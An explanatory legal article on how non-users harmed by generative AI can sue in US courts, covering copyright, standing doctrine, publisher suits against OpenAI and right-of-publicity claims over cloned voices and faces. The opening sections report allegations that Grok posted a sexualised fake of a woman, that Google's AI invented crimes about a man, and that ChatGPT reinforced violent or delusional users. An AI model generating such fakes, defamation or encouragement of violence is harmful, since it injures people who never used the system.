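# Who can sue when an AI system harms someone who owns none of its data or output

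## Who is harmed, whom they could sue, and why copyright does not help

Generative AI systems produce text, images, sound and video on request. Many of the lawsuits about them come from writers, artists and publishers who own works that companies copied to train the models. These systems can also harm people who own none of the training material and have no rights in the output. Often these people are non-users, harmed while someone else was using the system. To have a case, even a gravely injured person needs a legal rule that covers the harm and a defendant it applies to. In most AI cases, lawyers are still trying to apply rules older than the technology.

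Most claimants so far are people whom an AI system depicts, people about whom it generates falsehoods, or people whom one of its users attacks. In Berger Montague's *Jane Doe v. X.AI Corp* (2026), a complaint filed in federal court in California, a South Carolina woman alleges that xAI's chatbot, Grok, altered a photograph she had posted of herself and published a revealing fake on the social network X. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) let a Delaware suit go forward in which Robert Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist, accuses Google of defaming him through AI tools that generated accounts of crimes he says he never committed. Michigan Public (2026) reported on the suits that families brought against OpenAI after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In one complaint, a victim named Gebala alleges that the design of the model GPT-4o reinforced users' violent thoughts.

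One person can belong to two of these groups. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), an anonymous woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to write false clinical-style reports about her mental state and sent them to her family, colleagues and clients. She alleges both falsehoods about her and harassment by a user, so her lawyers can choose between bodies of law with quite different tests.

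### Whom they could sue

The most obvious person to sue is the user who asked for the image or fired the gun, but that user may be anonymous, dead, in prison or without money. Doe's complaint names two xAI companies but not the X user who requested the picture. Other plaintiffs sue both the user and the AI company. Reuters' *Family of Florida mass shooting victim sues OpenAI in US court* (2026) describes a suit against both OpenAI and the man charged with the shooting, over a killing at Florida State University.

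Besides the user, a victim could sue the developer, which builds the AI model, or the deployer, which offers it to the public in a product. OpenAI is both developer and deployer of ChatGPT, as xAI is of Grok. The two can be different companies when a developer releases a model for others to build on. Lieff Cabraser, a law firm with a separate class action against xAI over sexual abuse images of minors, announced that it had added the developer Stability AI as a defendant. The firm alleges that Stability released "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run, without adequate safeguards, and that other companies' apps for fabricating nude images use those models. Such a developer may never have dealt with the user or the victim, so the plaintiffs have to trace the harm to choices it made before releasing the model.

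Victims could also sue the platform on which the material spreads. Doe says that X at first refused to remove the image and took it down only on the third day. Platforms have a strong defense against such complaints in Section 230, the 1996 US statute that protects online services from liability for content supplied by others. Doe's lawyers therefore stress that Grok posted the picture from its own account. Some plaintiffs also sue executives. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, counted thirty further Tumbler Ridge complaints that name OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, alongside the company.

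People harmed by an AI system have two reasons to sue the company rather than its user. The company is more likely to be able to pay damages, and only the company can change the product. A court order against the stranger who requested Doe's picture would not stop other users from requesting similar ones.

### How a case moves through a US court

A civil case opens with a complaint, in which the plaintiff sets out the facts and one or more causes of action. A cause of action is a rule of law that entitles a particular kind of person to sue over a particular kind of wrong. The defendant commonly replies with a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case because the allegations would not justify a remedy even if they were true. The judge hears no evidence at this point and assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. Courts differ on how much the plaintiff must allege.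 Adams applied Delaware's lenient test, under which a claim survives if recovery is "reasonably conceivable". Federal courts require a plausible claim, which must be more than possible but need not be probable.

If a plaintiff survives a motion to dismiss, the case moves to discovery, where each side can demand documents and testimony from the other. Discovery matters a lot in AI cases because the company usually holds the records of what it tested, what its staff knew, and who received a given output. Either side can then seek summary judgment by arguing that the evidence is so one-sided that no reasonable jury could find for the opponent. Any remaining disputes go to trial.

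Most of the AI rulings that make the news come from the first of these stages. Starbuck sued Google in October 2025 and defeated its motion to dismiss in July 2026, with discovery still ahead. Adams wrote that the opinion conveyed "no agreement with the truth of the matters asserted". In the Tumbler Ridge litigation, OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss in September 2026 (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Even if all of them fail, the families will still have to prove their case.

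Someone whose picture is spreading today can ask for a preliminary injunction, a court order that binds the defendant while the case continues, rather than wait years for a trial. In federal court, the plaintiff must show that she will probably win, that she will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardship favours her, and that the order serves the public interest.

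### Two meanings of "standing"

In its strict sense, "standing" is the right to have a court hear one's case. In US federal courts it requires a concrete injury, caused by the defendant, that the court can remedy. Lawyers also use the term loosely, saying that a plaintiff "lacks standing" when the injury is real but the cause of action belongs to somebody else.

In 2018 the federal appeals court in New York decided *John Wiley & Sons, Inc. v. DRK Photo* on standing in the looser sense. DRK, a photo agency, wanted to sue the publisher Wiley for infringing copyright in a set of photographs. The photographers had given DRK the right to bring the claims, but it had never held any of the exclusive rights in the pictures. The trial judge said that DRK lacked "statutory standing", and the appeals court agreed that it could not sue. Judge Carney based the decision on the wording of the Copyright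 Act, which allows only owners to bring the claim.

Plaintiffs often have standing without a cause of action, or the reverse. A person with a gunshot wound clearly has a concrete injury, but may struggle to find a cause of action against the maker of a chatbot as well as the gunman. Conversely, a statute may give someone a right to sue over a breach that has done them no harm a federal court will recognise. A plaintiff without standing in the strict sense may still have a chance in a state court, since state courts follow their own rules on access, but a plaintiff without a cause of action has to find a different legal theory, because no court will be more receptive to the old one.

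A non-user therefore has to meet both requirements and then show that someone they can sue is responsible. Most non-users who rely on copyright fail the second requirement.

### Why copyright belongs to someone else

Copyright attracts victims because of its remedies. Project DISCO, a technology trade association's blog, says injunctions, takedown notices and statutory damages appeal to people whose real complaint has little to do with authorship. A takedown notice can get material off a website without a judge, and a court can award statutory damages without proof of financial loss. The association has an interest here because its members receive the notices, but its account of the incentive seems sound.

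Copyright does not help the subject of a false statement or the victim of a shooting, because nobody copied anything of theirs. A person in a picture can sue for copyright infringement only if they own an exclusive right in the picture. Section 501(b) of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* gives the right to sue to the "legal or beneficial owner of an exclusive right", and only for infringements that take place while that person owns it. The exclusive rights include copying a work, adapting it, distributing it and displaying it in public. An author who has sold the copyright in return for royalties is one example of a beneficial owner.

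Courts apply the rule strictly. In *Silvers v. Sony Pictures* (2005), the plaintiff had written a television script for hire, so the production company owned the copyright. The company later transferred its existing claims against Sony to her but kept the copyright. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that she could not sue, even though she had written the script.

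A person in a photograph has an even weaker position. Copyright in a photograph ordinarily belongs to the photographer or the photographer's employer. The pupil in a school portrait and the guest in a wedding picture own no rights in the image, and copyright does not protect their faces, because nobody authored them. A fake made from such a picture may well infringe copyright, but the claim belongs to the copyright owner.

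Selfies are the exception, because someone who takes her own picture owns it and can object when a company's system adapts it. But US law requires her to register the copyright before she sues, and under section 412 of the Copyright Act she generally cannot recover statutory damages or legal fees if the infringement began before registration. Few people register a selfie, so she is left with compensation for economic loss, which for a holiday snapshot is close to zero. Doe's complaint opens with claims of defective design and negligence, then turns to privacy and publicity.

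### *Garcia v. Google*

The fullest judicial treatment of this mismatch, the Ninth Circuit's *Garcia v. Google* (2015), predates generative AI. In 2011 the plaintiff, Cindy Lee Garcia, answered a casting call for an adventure film called *Desert Warrior*. She spoke two sentences and earned $500. The writer and director, Mark Basseley Youssef, put five seconds of her performance into an anti-Islamic film, *Innocence of Muslims*, and dubbed another voice over hers to insult the Prophet Mohammed. He uploaded a trailer to YouTube in June 2012. An Arabic translation set off protests across the Middle East, an Egyptian cleric called for the killing of everyone involved, and Garcia received death threats. The dubbing was crude, but like a modern deepfake it showed viewers a real woman saying something she had never said.

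Garcia sent Google, which owns YouTube, five copyright takedown notices, and Google refused them. She then sued in a California state court for invasion of privacy, portraying her in a false light and violating her right of publicity. Many US states recognize this right, which lets people control commercial use of their name, face or voice. The judge denied her a temporary order because she had not shown that she was likely to win. She dropped the case and the next day filed in federal court, where she asked for a preliminary injunction based only on copyright.

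The trial judge refused, but in February 2014 two of three appeal judges reversed that decision. They ordered Google to take the film down within twenty-four hours and at first kept the order secret. Fifteen months later the Ninth Circuit reheard the case with eleven judges, its version of a full court, and dissolved the order.

Garcia claimed no copyright in the film or the script, only in her own five-second performance, which the Copyright Office had refused to register separately from the film. Judge McKeown, writing for the majority, reasoned that if every performance were a separate work, each of the 20,000 extras in the *Lord of the Rings* films could claim a copyright. Copyright also protects a work only when its author, or someone acting with the author's authority, records it. Youssef's crew had recorded the performance, and Garcia insisted that she had never agreed to the finished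 film, so she could hardly argue that he had recorded it on her authority. Anyone depicted in a deepfake would face the same problem, because their main complaint is that they did not consent. Garcia also could not own the dubbed words, which she had neither written nor spoken. McKeown called her complaint a "legitimate and serious beef", but one that copyright could not settle.

Writing for the majority, McKeown accepted that Garcia genuinely feared for her life and reputation. But an injunction under copyright law has to prevent injury to a person's interests as an author, and Garcia's injuries were to her safety and good name. McKeown cited the wrestler Hulk Hogan, who had tried to use copyright to remove a sex tape from the website Gawker and had failed for the same reason. Copyright damages do not cover emotional distress either. These limits would also apply to a victim who owned the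 picture.

Two features of the case limit its reach. Garcia wanted an order forcing Google to act, which requires that the law and facts "clearly favor" the plaintiff, so the court never finally decided whether she owned anything. The judges also disagreed on the reasoning. Judge Watford would have ruled against her only because removing the film from YouTube would not have lifted the cleric's call to kill her. Judge Kozinski dissented because he thought she clearly owned a copyright in her performance, which was original and had been recorded, and she had signed nothing away. Yet his view would help few victims of AI fakes, who typically gave no performance. Obradovich points out in a *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* note that the federal appeals court in New York relied heavily on the majority's view only six weeks later, in a dispute over who owned a film.

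McKeown added that Garcia might have sought an injunction on other theories, such as the right of publicity or defamation. That was not much comfort to someone whom a state judge had already turned away on publicity and privacy. Still, these are the kinds of claim that a person can bring without owning the data or the output:

- **Publicity and privacy claims**, for someone whose face, voice or name another person has used.
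- **Sexual deepfake statutes**, for the person shown in a realistic sexual image fabricated or altered without consent.
- **Defamation**, for the subject of a false and damaging statement.
- **Product liability and negligence**, for someone injured by an unsafe design or by a company's carelessness.
- **European and British law**, including data protection, for the person whom the data describe.
- **Public enforcement**, in which a government or an organisation sues and the victim need not.

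## Standing in US federal courts

Anyone who brings one of these claims in a federal court must have standing under Article III of the US Constitution, which lets federal courts decide only "cases" and "controversies". The Supreme Court reads those words to exclude plaintiffs who have not suffered, and do not face, a real harm of their own, even if Congress has given them a right to sue by statute. A defendant can challenge standing at any stage, including on appeal, and a judge who notices that it is missing must act even if neither side objects.

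The difficult cases involve people whom an AI system has wronged without visible consequences so far, such as a woman depicted in a fake picture stored in a stranger's account.

### Injury, cause and remedy

The Supreme Court set out the modern test for standing in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). The plaintiff must have a concrete, personal injury that is actual or imminent, that the defendant caused, and that the court can remedy. In *Lujan*, environmental groups challenged a federal rule that ended American agencies' duty to consult about endangered species when funding projects abroad. Two members swore that they had travelled to Egypt and Sri Lanka to look for rare animals and hoped to go back, but neither had set a date. The Court held that a hope of returning "some day" was not an actual or imminent injury.

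*Spokeo, Inc. v. Robins* (2016) addressed what makes a harm "concrete". Spokeo, a website that compiles profiles of people, had described Thomas Robins as a wealthy married man with a graduate degree, and he said all of this was false. A federal statute requires companies that sell consumer reports to take care over accuracy. The Court held that a breach of the statute was not enough by itself for standing, since a wrong postcode, for example, would rarely hurt anyone. But it accepted that a harm can be concrete without being physical or financial, and sent the case back. The Ninth Circuit then decided that Robins had standing, because errors about a person's work and education could damage his prospects.

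To have standing, a plaintiff must trace the harm to the defendant and not to the independent choice of somebody outside the case. This can be hard for non-users, because a user usually stands between the company and the injury, but the test is looser than the causation rules of negligence law. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court accepted a causal chain that depended on other people's predictable reactions. When a company's own system generates the picture or the false accusation, the chain is short. In a shooting, the company will argue that the gunman made his own decision. A plausible allegation that the chatbot encouraged him should probably satisfy Article III, though it may still fail under negligence law.

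The remedy requirement is rarely an obstacle for someone who wants money for a past injury. It matters more for someone who wants a court order because, for example, an order against a developer cannot remove a picture from strangers' phones.

Plaintiffs must support all three elements of standing more strongly as the case proceeds, first with allegations and later with evidence. A court that finds standing on a motion to dismiss can therefore later find that the plaintiff lacks it.

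### *TransUnion v. Ramirez*

The leading case on concrete injury concerned crude name-matching software. TransUnion, a credit bureau, sold an add-on to its credit reports that compared consumers' names with a list kept by the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) of terrorists, drug traffickers and others with whom American businesses may not deal. The software checked only first and last names, so it flagged law-abiding people who shared a name with someone on the list. Sergio Ramirez learned he had been flagged when a car dealer refused to sell him a car.

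Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with the same kind of alert in their files, and a jury awarded them more than $60 million. In 2021 the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that only 1,853 of them had standing to claim damages for the false alerts, because TransUnion had sent their reports to businesses. The other 6,332 had not proved that TransUnion had given their alerts to anyone.

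Justice Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, asked whether the new harm was close, though not necessarily identical, to a harm for which American courts have traditionally allowed people to sue. He named damage to reputation, disclosure of private information and intrusion upon seclusion (prying into someone's private life) as intangible harms that qualify. He compared the harm to the 1,853 with defamation, because businesses had received reports suggesting that these consumers might be terrorists. Defamation requires publication, meaning delivery of the false statement to someone other than its subject. Kavanaugh therefore likened the other 6,332 files to an insulting letter that its writer leaves in a desk drawer.

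The 6,332 class members also argued that TransUnion might have sent out their reports at any time. Kavanaugh replied that a serious risk of future harm can justify an order to prevent it, but does not by itself justify damages. He left open whether someone who knew of the risk could recover for the distress it caused, but most of these class members had not shown that they even knew about the alerts.

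Justice Thomas, dissenting in TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez, argued that the majority had its history wrong. He wrote that early American courts let people sue over violations of their individual rights without further proof of harm, and required special damage only when a plaintiff sued over a duty owed to the whole community. On that view, all 8,185 class members had standing because the statute protected each of them. His position lost 5–4, and lower courts must follow the majority.

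The ruling left lower courts to decide whether delivering a false report is enough for standing if nobody reads and understands it. Fernandez applied to rent an apartment in Maryland, and RentGrow, a tenant-screening company, sent the landlord a report with a misleading possible match to the OFAC list. The property manager did not know what OFAC was and had ignored that part of the report. According to the law firm McGlinchey's *4th Circuit Holds Rental Applicant Lacks Standing to Bring FCRA Claims*, the trial judge thought that sending the report was enough. The Fourth Circuit (2024), the federal appeals court for Maryland and nearby states, disagreed. It required that the information be "brought to the attention of a third party who understood its defamatory significance". Both sides had already gathered evidence, so the court relied on what the staff remembered rather than on Fernandez's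 allegations.

### The publishers' cases against OpenAI

Most of the standing rulings on generative AI come from suits by news publishers that own articles in the training data. Several sued under section 1202 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids removing a work's title, author's name or copyright notice with reason to know that this will help someone infringe copyright. The publishers allege that OpenAI removed this information while preparing text to train ChatGPT.

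In *Raw Story Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc.*, Judge McMahon (2024) dismissed the claim of two news sites, Raw Story and AlterNet. The sites compared their injury to interference with property. McMahon rejected the comparison because section 1202 protects only an article's credits, so a company could copy whole articles without breaching it if it kept the credits. The sites had not alleged that ChatGPT had given anyone a copy without the credits, and without that allegation she could find no older harm that resembled theirs. She suspected that their real grievance was that OpenAI had used the articles without paying.

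In *The Intercept Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc.* (2025), Judge Jed Rakoff of the same Manhattan court found that The Intercept had standing to bring a very similar complaint. He treated the protection of credits as another of the author's property rights, which Congress had added to a body of copyright law older than the Constitution. He rejected the objection by OpenAI and its co-defendant, Microsoft, that nobody outside the companies had seen the copies with the credits removed.

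The judges differed mainly on which traditional harm to compare the alleged injury to. Defamation requires that the statement reach someone else, but a copyright owner can sue over an unauthorized copy that nobody reads. The facts also differed a little, since The Intercept's data scientist had made ChatGPT reproduce parts of three of its articles, whereas Raw Story had no such example. In April 2025 the Southern District of New York (2025), where both judges sit, also found standing in *The New York Times*'s case, but held that the newspaper had not adequately stated its claim over the removal of credits.

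Raw Story and AlterNet asked to amend their complaint, but McMahon refused. Judge Stein, who had taken over the cases, declined to reconsider, according to the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. On appeal, OpenAI argued in its *Brief of Defendants-Appellees* (2025) that, by the publishers' own account, it had copied the articles before removing the credits, so the removal could not have caused the copying.

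On December 4, 2026, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, revived Raw Story's case against OpenAI by two votes to one. Faisal (2026), in *US Appeals Court Revives Raw Story's Copyright Case Against OpenAI*, reports that Judge Wesley, writing for the majority, found it plausible that removing the credits involved making unauthorized copies. Judge Jacobs dissented, reasoning that the sites would have suffered the same harm had the credits stayed on. The majority left open whether removing credits is an injury by itself. Raw Story (2026), reporting on its own case, said the judges told the trial court to let the publishers amend their complaint. The ruling does not decide whether OpenAI broke the law.

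The Ninth Circuit had reached a similar result on standing in September 2026. The plaintiffs were programmers who feared that GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, would reproduce their work without attribution, and they had examples of it producing nearly identical copies. The court accepted that they faced a substantial risk of injury and so had standing. But Judge Miller (2026), in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.*, rejected their claim for lack of a cause of action, because Copilot writes new code that never carried the credits and so does not "remove" them.

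### What these rulings mean for people who own nothing

The publishers succeeded by comparing their injury with copyright infringement, and only a copyright owner can make that comparison. OpenAI pointed out in its brief that the Act lets "any person" injured by a breach of section 1202 sue, whether or not they own the work. But someone who merely appears in an article or photograph cannot say that copying it took anything of theirs, so they would need to show some other long-recognized harm to have standing.

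People whose material has gone no further than a training set may struggle to show a concrete injury. According to the law blog Inside Class Actions, the users in *Thele v. Google*, decided in California in July 2026, complained that Google had switched on Gemini features in their email and chat accounts by default. The judge found no concrete injury because they had alleged only what Gemini could do with their data, not what it had done. A person who knows only that a model trained on her photograph, or that it could generate a fake of her, has much the same problem.

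A non-owner has a stronger case for standing when a system generates something about them and someone else sees it. While contesting Raw Story's standing, OpenAI conceded that passing on text without its credits would resemble several traditional legal wrongs, and it cited defamation and false light cases. A man whom a chatbot accuses of a crime would be suing for defamation itself, so he does not need the analogy. If a user read and believed the accusation, his injury is one that courts have recognized for centuries.

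### One hundred women

Suppose that users of an AI tool make sexual images of 100 women without their consent. The users post the images of 20 women online and keep the images of the other 80 in their accounts. All 100 women sue the AI company in federal court for damages.

The 20 are in much the same position as the 1,853 class members in *TransUnion*. If viewers believed the pictures were real, the harm closely resembles defamation, and a woman who lost work or had to pay for help also has a financial injury. Under the Fourth Circuit's approach, she would still need evidence that somebody saw the picture and recognized her. A message from a colleague would be enough, but a view count might not be, because the viewers may not have known who she was. If the user had labelled the image as fake, viewers would not have been misled about her, and she would do better to rely on the unauthorized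 use of her likeness, which does not require deception.

The company would argue that the other 80 resemble the 6,332, but TransUnion's alerts about those people never left its own files, while the tool delivered these images to its users, who are third parties. That is arguably publication under defamation law. Still, the user requested the image and knew it was false, so it cannot have lowered his opinion of the woman in the way defamation law is meant to address.

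Intrusion upon seclusion might fit better, because it doesn't require an audience. The company would argue that its user didn't pry into anything, because the tool invented the body in the picture. Whether that argument succeeds depends on how closely the court requires the harm to match the tort, and the appeals courts differ on this. In *Gadelhak v. AT&T Services* (2020), the Seventh Circuit, based in Chicago, held that a few unwanted text messages resembled intrusion closely enough, because the harm was of the same kind, though much slighter. The Eleventh Circuit, based in Atlanta, was stricter in *Hunstein v. Preferred Collection* (2022), where a debt collector had passed details of a man's debt to the firm that printed its letters. The court compared this with the public disclosure of private facts and found no standing, because nothing had become public. The 80 would have a fair chance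 in the Seventh Circuit but a poor one in the Eleventh.

Use of likeness is probably the best comparison for the 80 women. That long-recognized wrong consists of exploiting someone's identity for one's own benefit, and the company supplied each woman's face to a customer, perhaps for a fee. *Azuz v. Accucom* (2025) shows the limits of this comparison. According to *Illinois Federal Court Finds Self-Inflicted Injury Insufficient To Confer Article III Standing* (Maatman, Donoho and colleagues, 2025), a woman sued a people-search website for using names like hers in its advertising. The judge found no standing because only her own lawyer had ever searched for her there. The 80 women can answer that a stranger requested their pictures and looked at them.

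Some of the 80 may have learned about the images, perhaps from the police, and suffered distress. The Supreme Court left open in *TransUnion* whether such distress is enough for standing. Others would know nothing until a lawyer found them in the company's records. A class action would not let them recover damages, because the Court also held that every class member must have standing to do so.

No federal court appears to have ruled on whether the victim of a sexual deepfake has standing. Companies may see little point in contesting standing when an image has spread widely, and a victim who does not know that an image exists cannot sue. The closest ruling, which offers little guidance on victims, came in X's challenge to Minnesota's law against election deepfakes. FindLaw reports that Judge Provinzino dismissed X's argument that Section 230 overrides the state law, because X had shown no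 injury from the law.

### Orders against future images

A plaintiff needs standing for each remedy she requests, so a woman who can seek damages for one AI-generated image may lack standing to seek an order against future ones. The rule comes from *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983). Adolph Lyons alleged that police officers had stopped him over a broken taillight and choked him unconscious, though he had not resisted. He sought damages and an order restricting chokeholds throughout the city. The Supreme Court let him pursue damages but refused to consider the order, because he could not show that the police were likely to stop him and choke him again.

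By the same reasoning, one of the 20 could ask a court to make the company take down pictures that are still online, because that harm continues. If she wants the company to stop the tool from generating sexual images of her, she has to show that someone is likely to request more. She might prove that the same user still has an account, or that several users have already targeted her. An order protecting all women would be harder to justify, since she would be asking mostly on behalf of others.

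The AI cases suggest how much evidence this takes. Judge McMahon thought ChatGPT was unlikely to reproduce one of Raw Story's articles because it had learned from so much other text, and she would not rely on plagiarism statistics for an older version. The programmers in the GitHub case did better with examples of the tool producing their own code. A plaintiff should therefore collect outputs about herself, since general statistics about the tool may not be enough.

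The 80 could have a stronger case for an order than for damages. *TransUnion* allows someone who faces an imminent and substantial risk of harm to ask a court to prevent it, and users here have posted 20 of the 100 sets. No fixed percentage makes a risk substantial, but one in five is far better evidence of risk than Raw Story had. Each of the 80 could ask the court to make the company delete the images from its users' accounts before anyone posts them, if the user has not already saved a copy elsewhere.

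### State courts

The Supreme Court confirmed in *ASARCO v. Kadish* (1989) that Article III does not bind state courts, even when they decide federal claims. Justice Thomas wrote in his *TransUnion* dissent that the company's victory might be pyrrhic, because people like the 6,332 class members without standing could take the same claims to state courts. Some deepfake victims already sue in state court. Axios' *Women's deepfake lawsuit targets AI porn industry* (2026) reports that three women sued several men and companies in Arizona state court in January 2026, alleging that the defendants had used AI to make sexual videos from their Instagram posts.

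A company can often move a state case into federal court, for instance when the plaintiff lives in another state and more than $75,000 is at stake. But if the federal judge finds that the plaintiff lacks standing, federal law requires the judge to send the case back rather than dismiss it. In *Collier v. SP Plus* (2018), a parking company moved a suit by customers to federal court and then asked the judge to dismiss it for lack of concrete injury. The Seventh Circuit returned it to state court.

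In *The Article III Standing Problem for AI-Scraping Anti-Circumvention Claims*, Gibson Dunn lawyers Vandevelde, Samplin and Leopold (2026) recommend standing as a defense in copyright-related AI cases because it can end a suit before expensive discovery begins. They relied partly on McMahon's ruling, which the Second Circuit has since set aside. Even if the defense succeeds in federal court, a plaintiff with a claim that a state court will hear can still sue there.

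Plaintiffs sometimes limit their claims to keep a case out of federal court. Clearview AI built a face-recognition service from social media photographs without asking the people in them. In *Thornley v. Clearview AI* (2021), the plaintiffs sued in an Illinois court under a state law that forbids companies to profit from people's biometric data, and that doesn't require plaintiffs to own the photographs. They limited the class to people who had suffered no injury beyond the violation of that law. Clearview moved the case to federal court and, in a reversal of the usual roles, argued that the plaintiffs had a concrete injury, which the plaintiffs denied. The Seventh Circuit agreed with the plaintiffs, and the case went back to the Illinois court.

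Suing in state court does not always avoid the injury requirement, because each state sets its own rules. North Carolina's highest court decided in 2021 that the state constitution does not require a factual injury when a statute gives someone a right to sue, while Texas courts apply a test close to the federal one. California has no equivalent of Article III, but a state appeals court still rejected a job applicant's suit in *Limon v. Circle K Stores* (2022). He had already lost in federal court for lack of a concrete injury, and the California court read the federal statute he sued under as requiring one too.

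## Claims over a copied face, voice or name

The most direct claim for someone whose face, voice or name an AI system has copied is under the right of publicity, which doesn't depend on who owns the photograph or recording behind the copy. The right exists only under state law. More than thirty states have a statute on it, according to Schneider (2026), in *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue*. Most courts apply the law of the state where the plaintiff lives, so a company can face quite different claims over a single product.

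### The tests in California and New York

California has two versions of the right. Under the version courts developed, a plaintiff must show that the defendant used her identity to its own advantage, without her consent, and that this injured her. The other version is section 3344 of the Civil Code, which covers a person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness. According to *Reface/Off*, a commentary by the law firm Perkins Coie, a section 3344 claim also requires that the defendant knew it was using the plaintiff's identity and that the use was directly connected to a commercial purpose.

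New York courts have not created a common-law right over a person's name or likeness, so a plaintiff there depends on sections 50 and 51 of the state's Civil Rights Law. She must show that the defendant used her name, picture or voice in New York, for advertising or trade, without her written consent. She has one year from first publication to sue.

Judge Oetken (2025) applied the New York law to cloned voices in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc*. Two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, had sold recordings through the freelance marketplace Fiverr for $1,200 and $400. They allege that the buyers worked for Lovo, a text-to-speech company, and promised to use the recordings only for research or internal tests. Lovo then sold clones of both voices to its subscribers under the names "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman". The actors found out when they heard a podcast whose narrator sounded exactly like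 Lehrman.

Lovo asked Judge Oetken to dismiss the case, arguing that because New York had added a section on digital replicas of dead people in 2021, the legislature must have meant to leave out replicas of the living. Oetken disagreed. New York's highest court had already held in 2018 that a computer-generated image can count as a person's "portrait", so the legislature did not need to add protection for living people, and he saw no reason to read "voice" more narrowly. The invented names did not help Lovo either, because people who knew the actors recognized their voices.

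The one-year limit was a harder problem, since Lovo had begun marketing the clones well over a year before the actors sued. Oetken let the claim continue because the software keeps producing new speech, and each clip might count as a new publication. That reasoning could help many victims of AI copies, who often discover them late. But he was assuming that the actors' allegations were true, and the case may never reach a trial. In May 2026 he paused it because Lovo had filed for bankruptcy with about $245,000 in assets, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026).

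The actors' federal trademark claim failed because they had not shown that the public treated their voices as a sign of where a product came from. Oetken also dismissed their unjust enrichment claim against Lovo, because New York's Civil Rights Law replaces such claims.

### Ordinary people, and what they can win

FlowingData's *Why sue Grammarly* (2026) quotes the journalist Julia Angwin, who complains that some states protect only celebrities while others protect everyone. California and New York protect everyone. Ohio and Indiana require that the person's identity have commercial value. Someone who isn't famous may still meet that requirement, because a company that uses their name to sell something has arguably shown that the name has value.

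People sued people-search websites for using their identities before similar lawsuits over generative AI. Spokeo, the company that Thomas Robins sued over his false profile, attracts subscribers with "teasers", partly redacted profiles of real people. In *Kellman et al v. Spokeo, Inc*, Judge Orrick (2022) refused to dismiss the publicity claims of people shown in them. Law360's *Spokeo Reaches $10M Settlement In Right Of Publicity Row* reports that the company later agreed to pay $10 million to settle with plaintiffs from nine states. ZoomInfo also lost its motion to dismiss in a similar suit, *Martinez v ZoomInfo Technologies Inc Order Denying MTD* (2022), where it argued that the plaintiff had no standing and that its use of her identity was newsworthy.

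The states also differ in the minimum that a successful living plaintiff receives and in how long the right lasts after death:

| State | Whose identity counts | Minimum damages | Protection after death |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Anyone's | $750 | 70 years, if the identity has commercial value |
| New York | Anyone's | None | 40 years, if the identity has commercial value |
| Tennessee | Anyone's | None | 10 years, then for as long as commercial use continues |
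| Illinois | Anyone's | $1,000 | 50 years |
| Washington | Anyone's | $1,500 | 10 years, or 75 if the identity has commercial value |
| Indiana | Only one with commercial value | $1,000 | 100 years |
| Ohio | Only one with commercial value | $2,500 | 60 years |

Plaintiffs who can prove a loss larger than the minimum can recover that instead, and several states add the defendant's profits. But an unknown person usually has no lost fees to point to, and a company can argue that its product would have earned just as much without her. It is also hard to recover the minimum more than once. In *Miller v. Collectors Universe* (2008), a company put a man's name and signature on 14,060 certificates without his consent. He asked for $750 for each one, more than $10.5 million, and a California appeals court allowed him a single $750. California also makes the loser pay the winner's legal fees, which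 helps people with strong claims but deters those with doubtful ones.

A court order may therefore help her more than damages would. Schneider notes that California amended section 3344 in 2025 to add injunctions to the remedies.

### Uses without a commercial purpose

A man who fakes his neighbor's voice as a prank is not selling anything, so a claim under New York's law or section 3344 would fail. California's court-made right of publicity is more promising because the defendant's advantage need not be financial. The company that supplied the cloning tool is usually in business to make money, but the plaintiff still has to connect her own identity to its sales. This was easy in *Lehrman* because Lovo used the cloned voices in advertisements and tutorials, and the clones were part of what it sold. Jane Doe, whose complaint against xAI includes a publicity claim, has to show a similar connection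 between her picture and xAI's business.

Angwin's own case will test whether such claims cover names used inside a product. In August 2025, the writing assistant Grammarly introduced Expert Review for paying subscribers. It attached comments such as "Sharpen the opening" to a user's text, under the names of well-known writers who had not agreed to take part. In *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), a class action filed in New York, she alleges that Grammarly's owner used her name and those of hundreds of others to sell subscriptions at $12 a month. Users who clicked a comment saw the suggestion described as "inspired" by the expert, so the company may argue that it was only crediting published work. Angwin argues that users thought she had taken part and might blame her for bad advice.

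Superhuman switched the feature off on the day she sued, and no court appears to have ruled on her claims yet. Because Superhuman has its headquarters in California, she is suing under that state's court-made right on behalf of a nationwide class. But she lives in New York, where that right doesn't exist. If the judge applies the law of each person's home state, the class might have to split up or shrink.

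### When a user makes the copy

Most AI companies do not choose whom their systems depict. A user types a name or uploads a photograph, and the company can say that it neither knew about the person nor used her identity. In *Kyland Young v. NeoCortext, Inc* (2024), decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, the company itself offered the celebrities. NeoCortext's app, Reface, puts the user's face on a celebrity's body in clips from films and television. The celebrities included Kyland Young, a contestant on the reality show *Big Brother*. Free clips carried a watermark with the app's name, which users could remove by subscribing. Young argued that the free clips of him were advertisements for the subscription.

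NeoCortext argued that it had not "knowingly" used Young's identity. The judges rejected this because the company had allegedly stocked the database with clips of him and let users search for people by name. They were reviewing the company's early request to throw out the case as an attack on free speech, and they decided whether Young's claim could proceed by applying the same test as on a motion to dismiss. The decision is unpublished, so it does not bind other courts.

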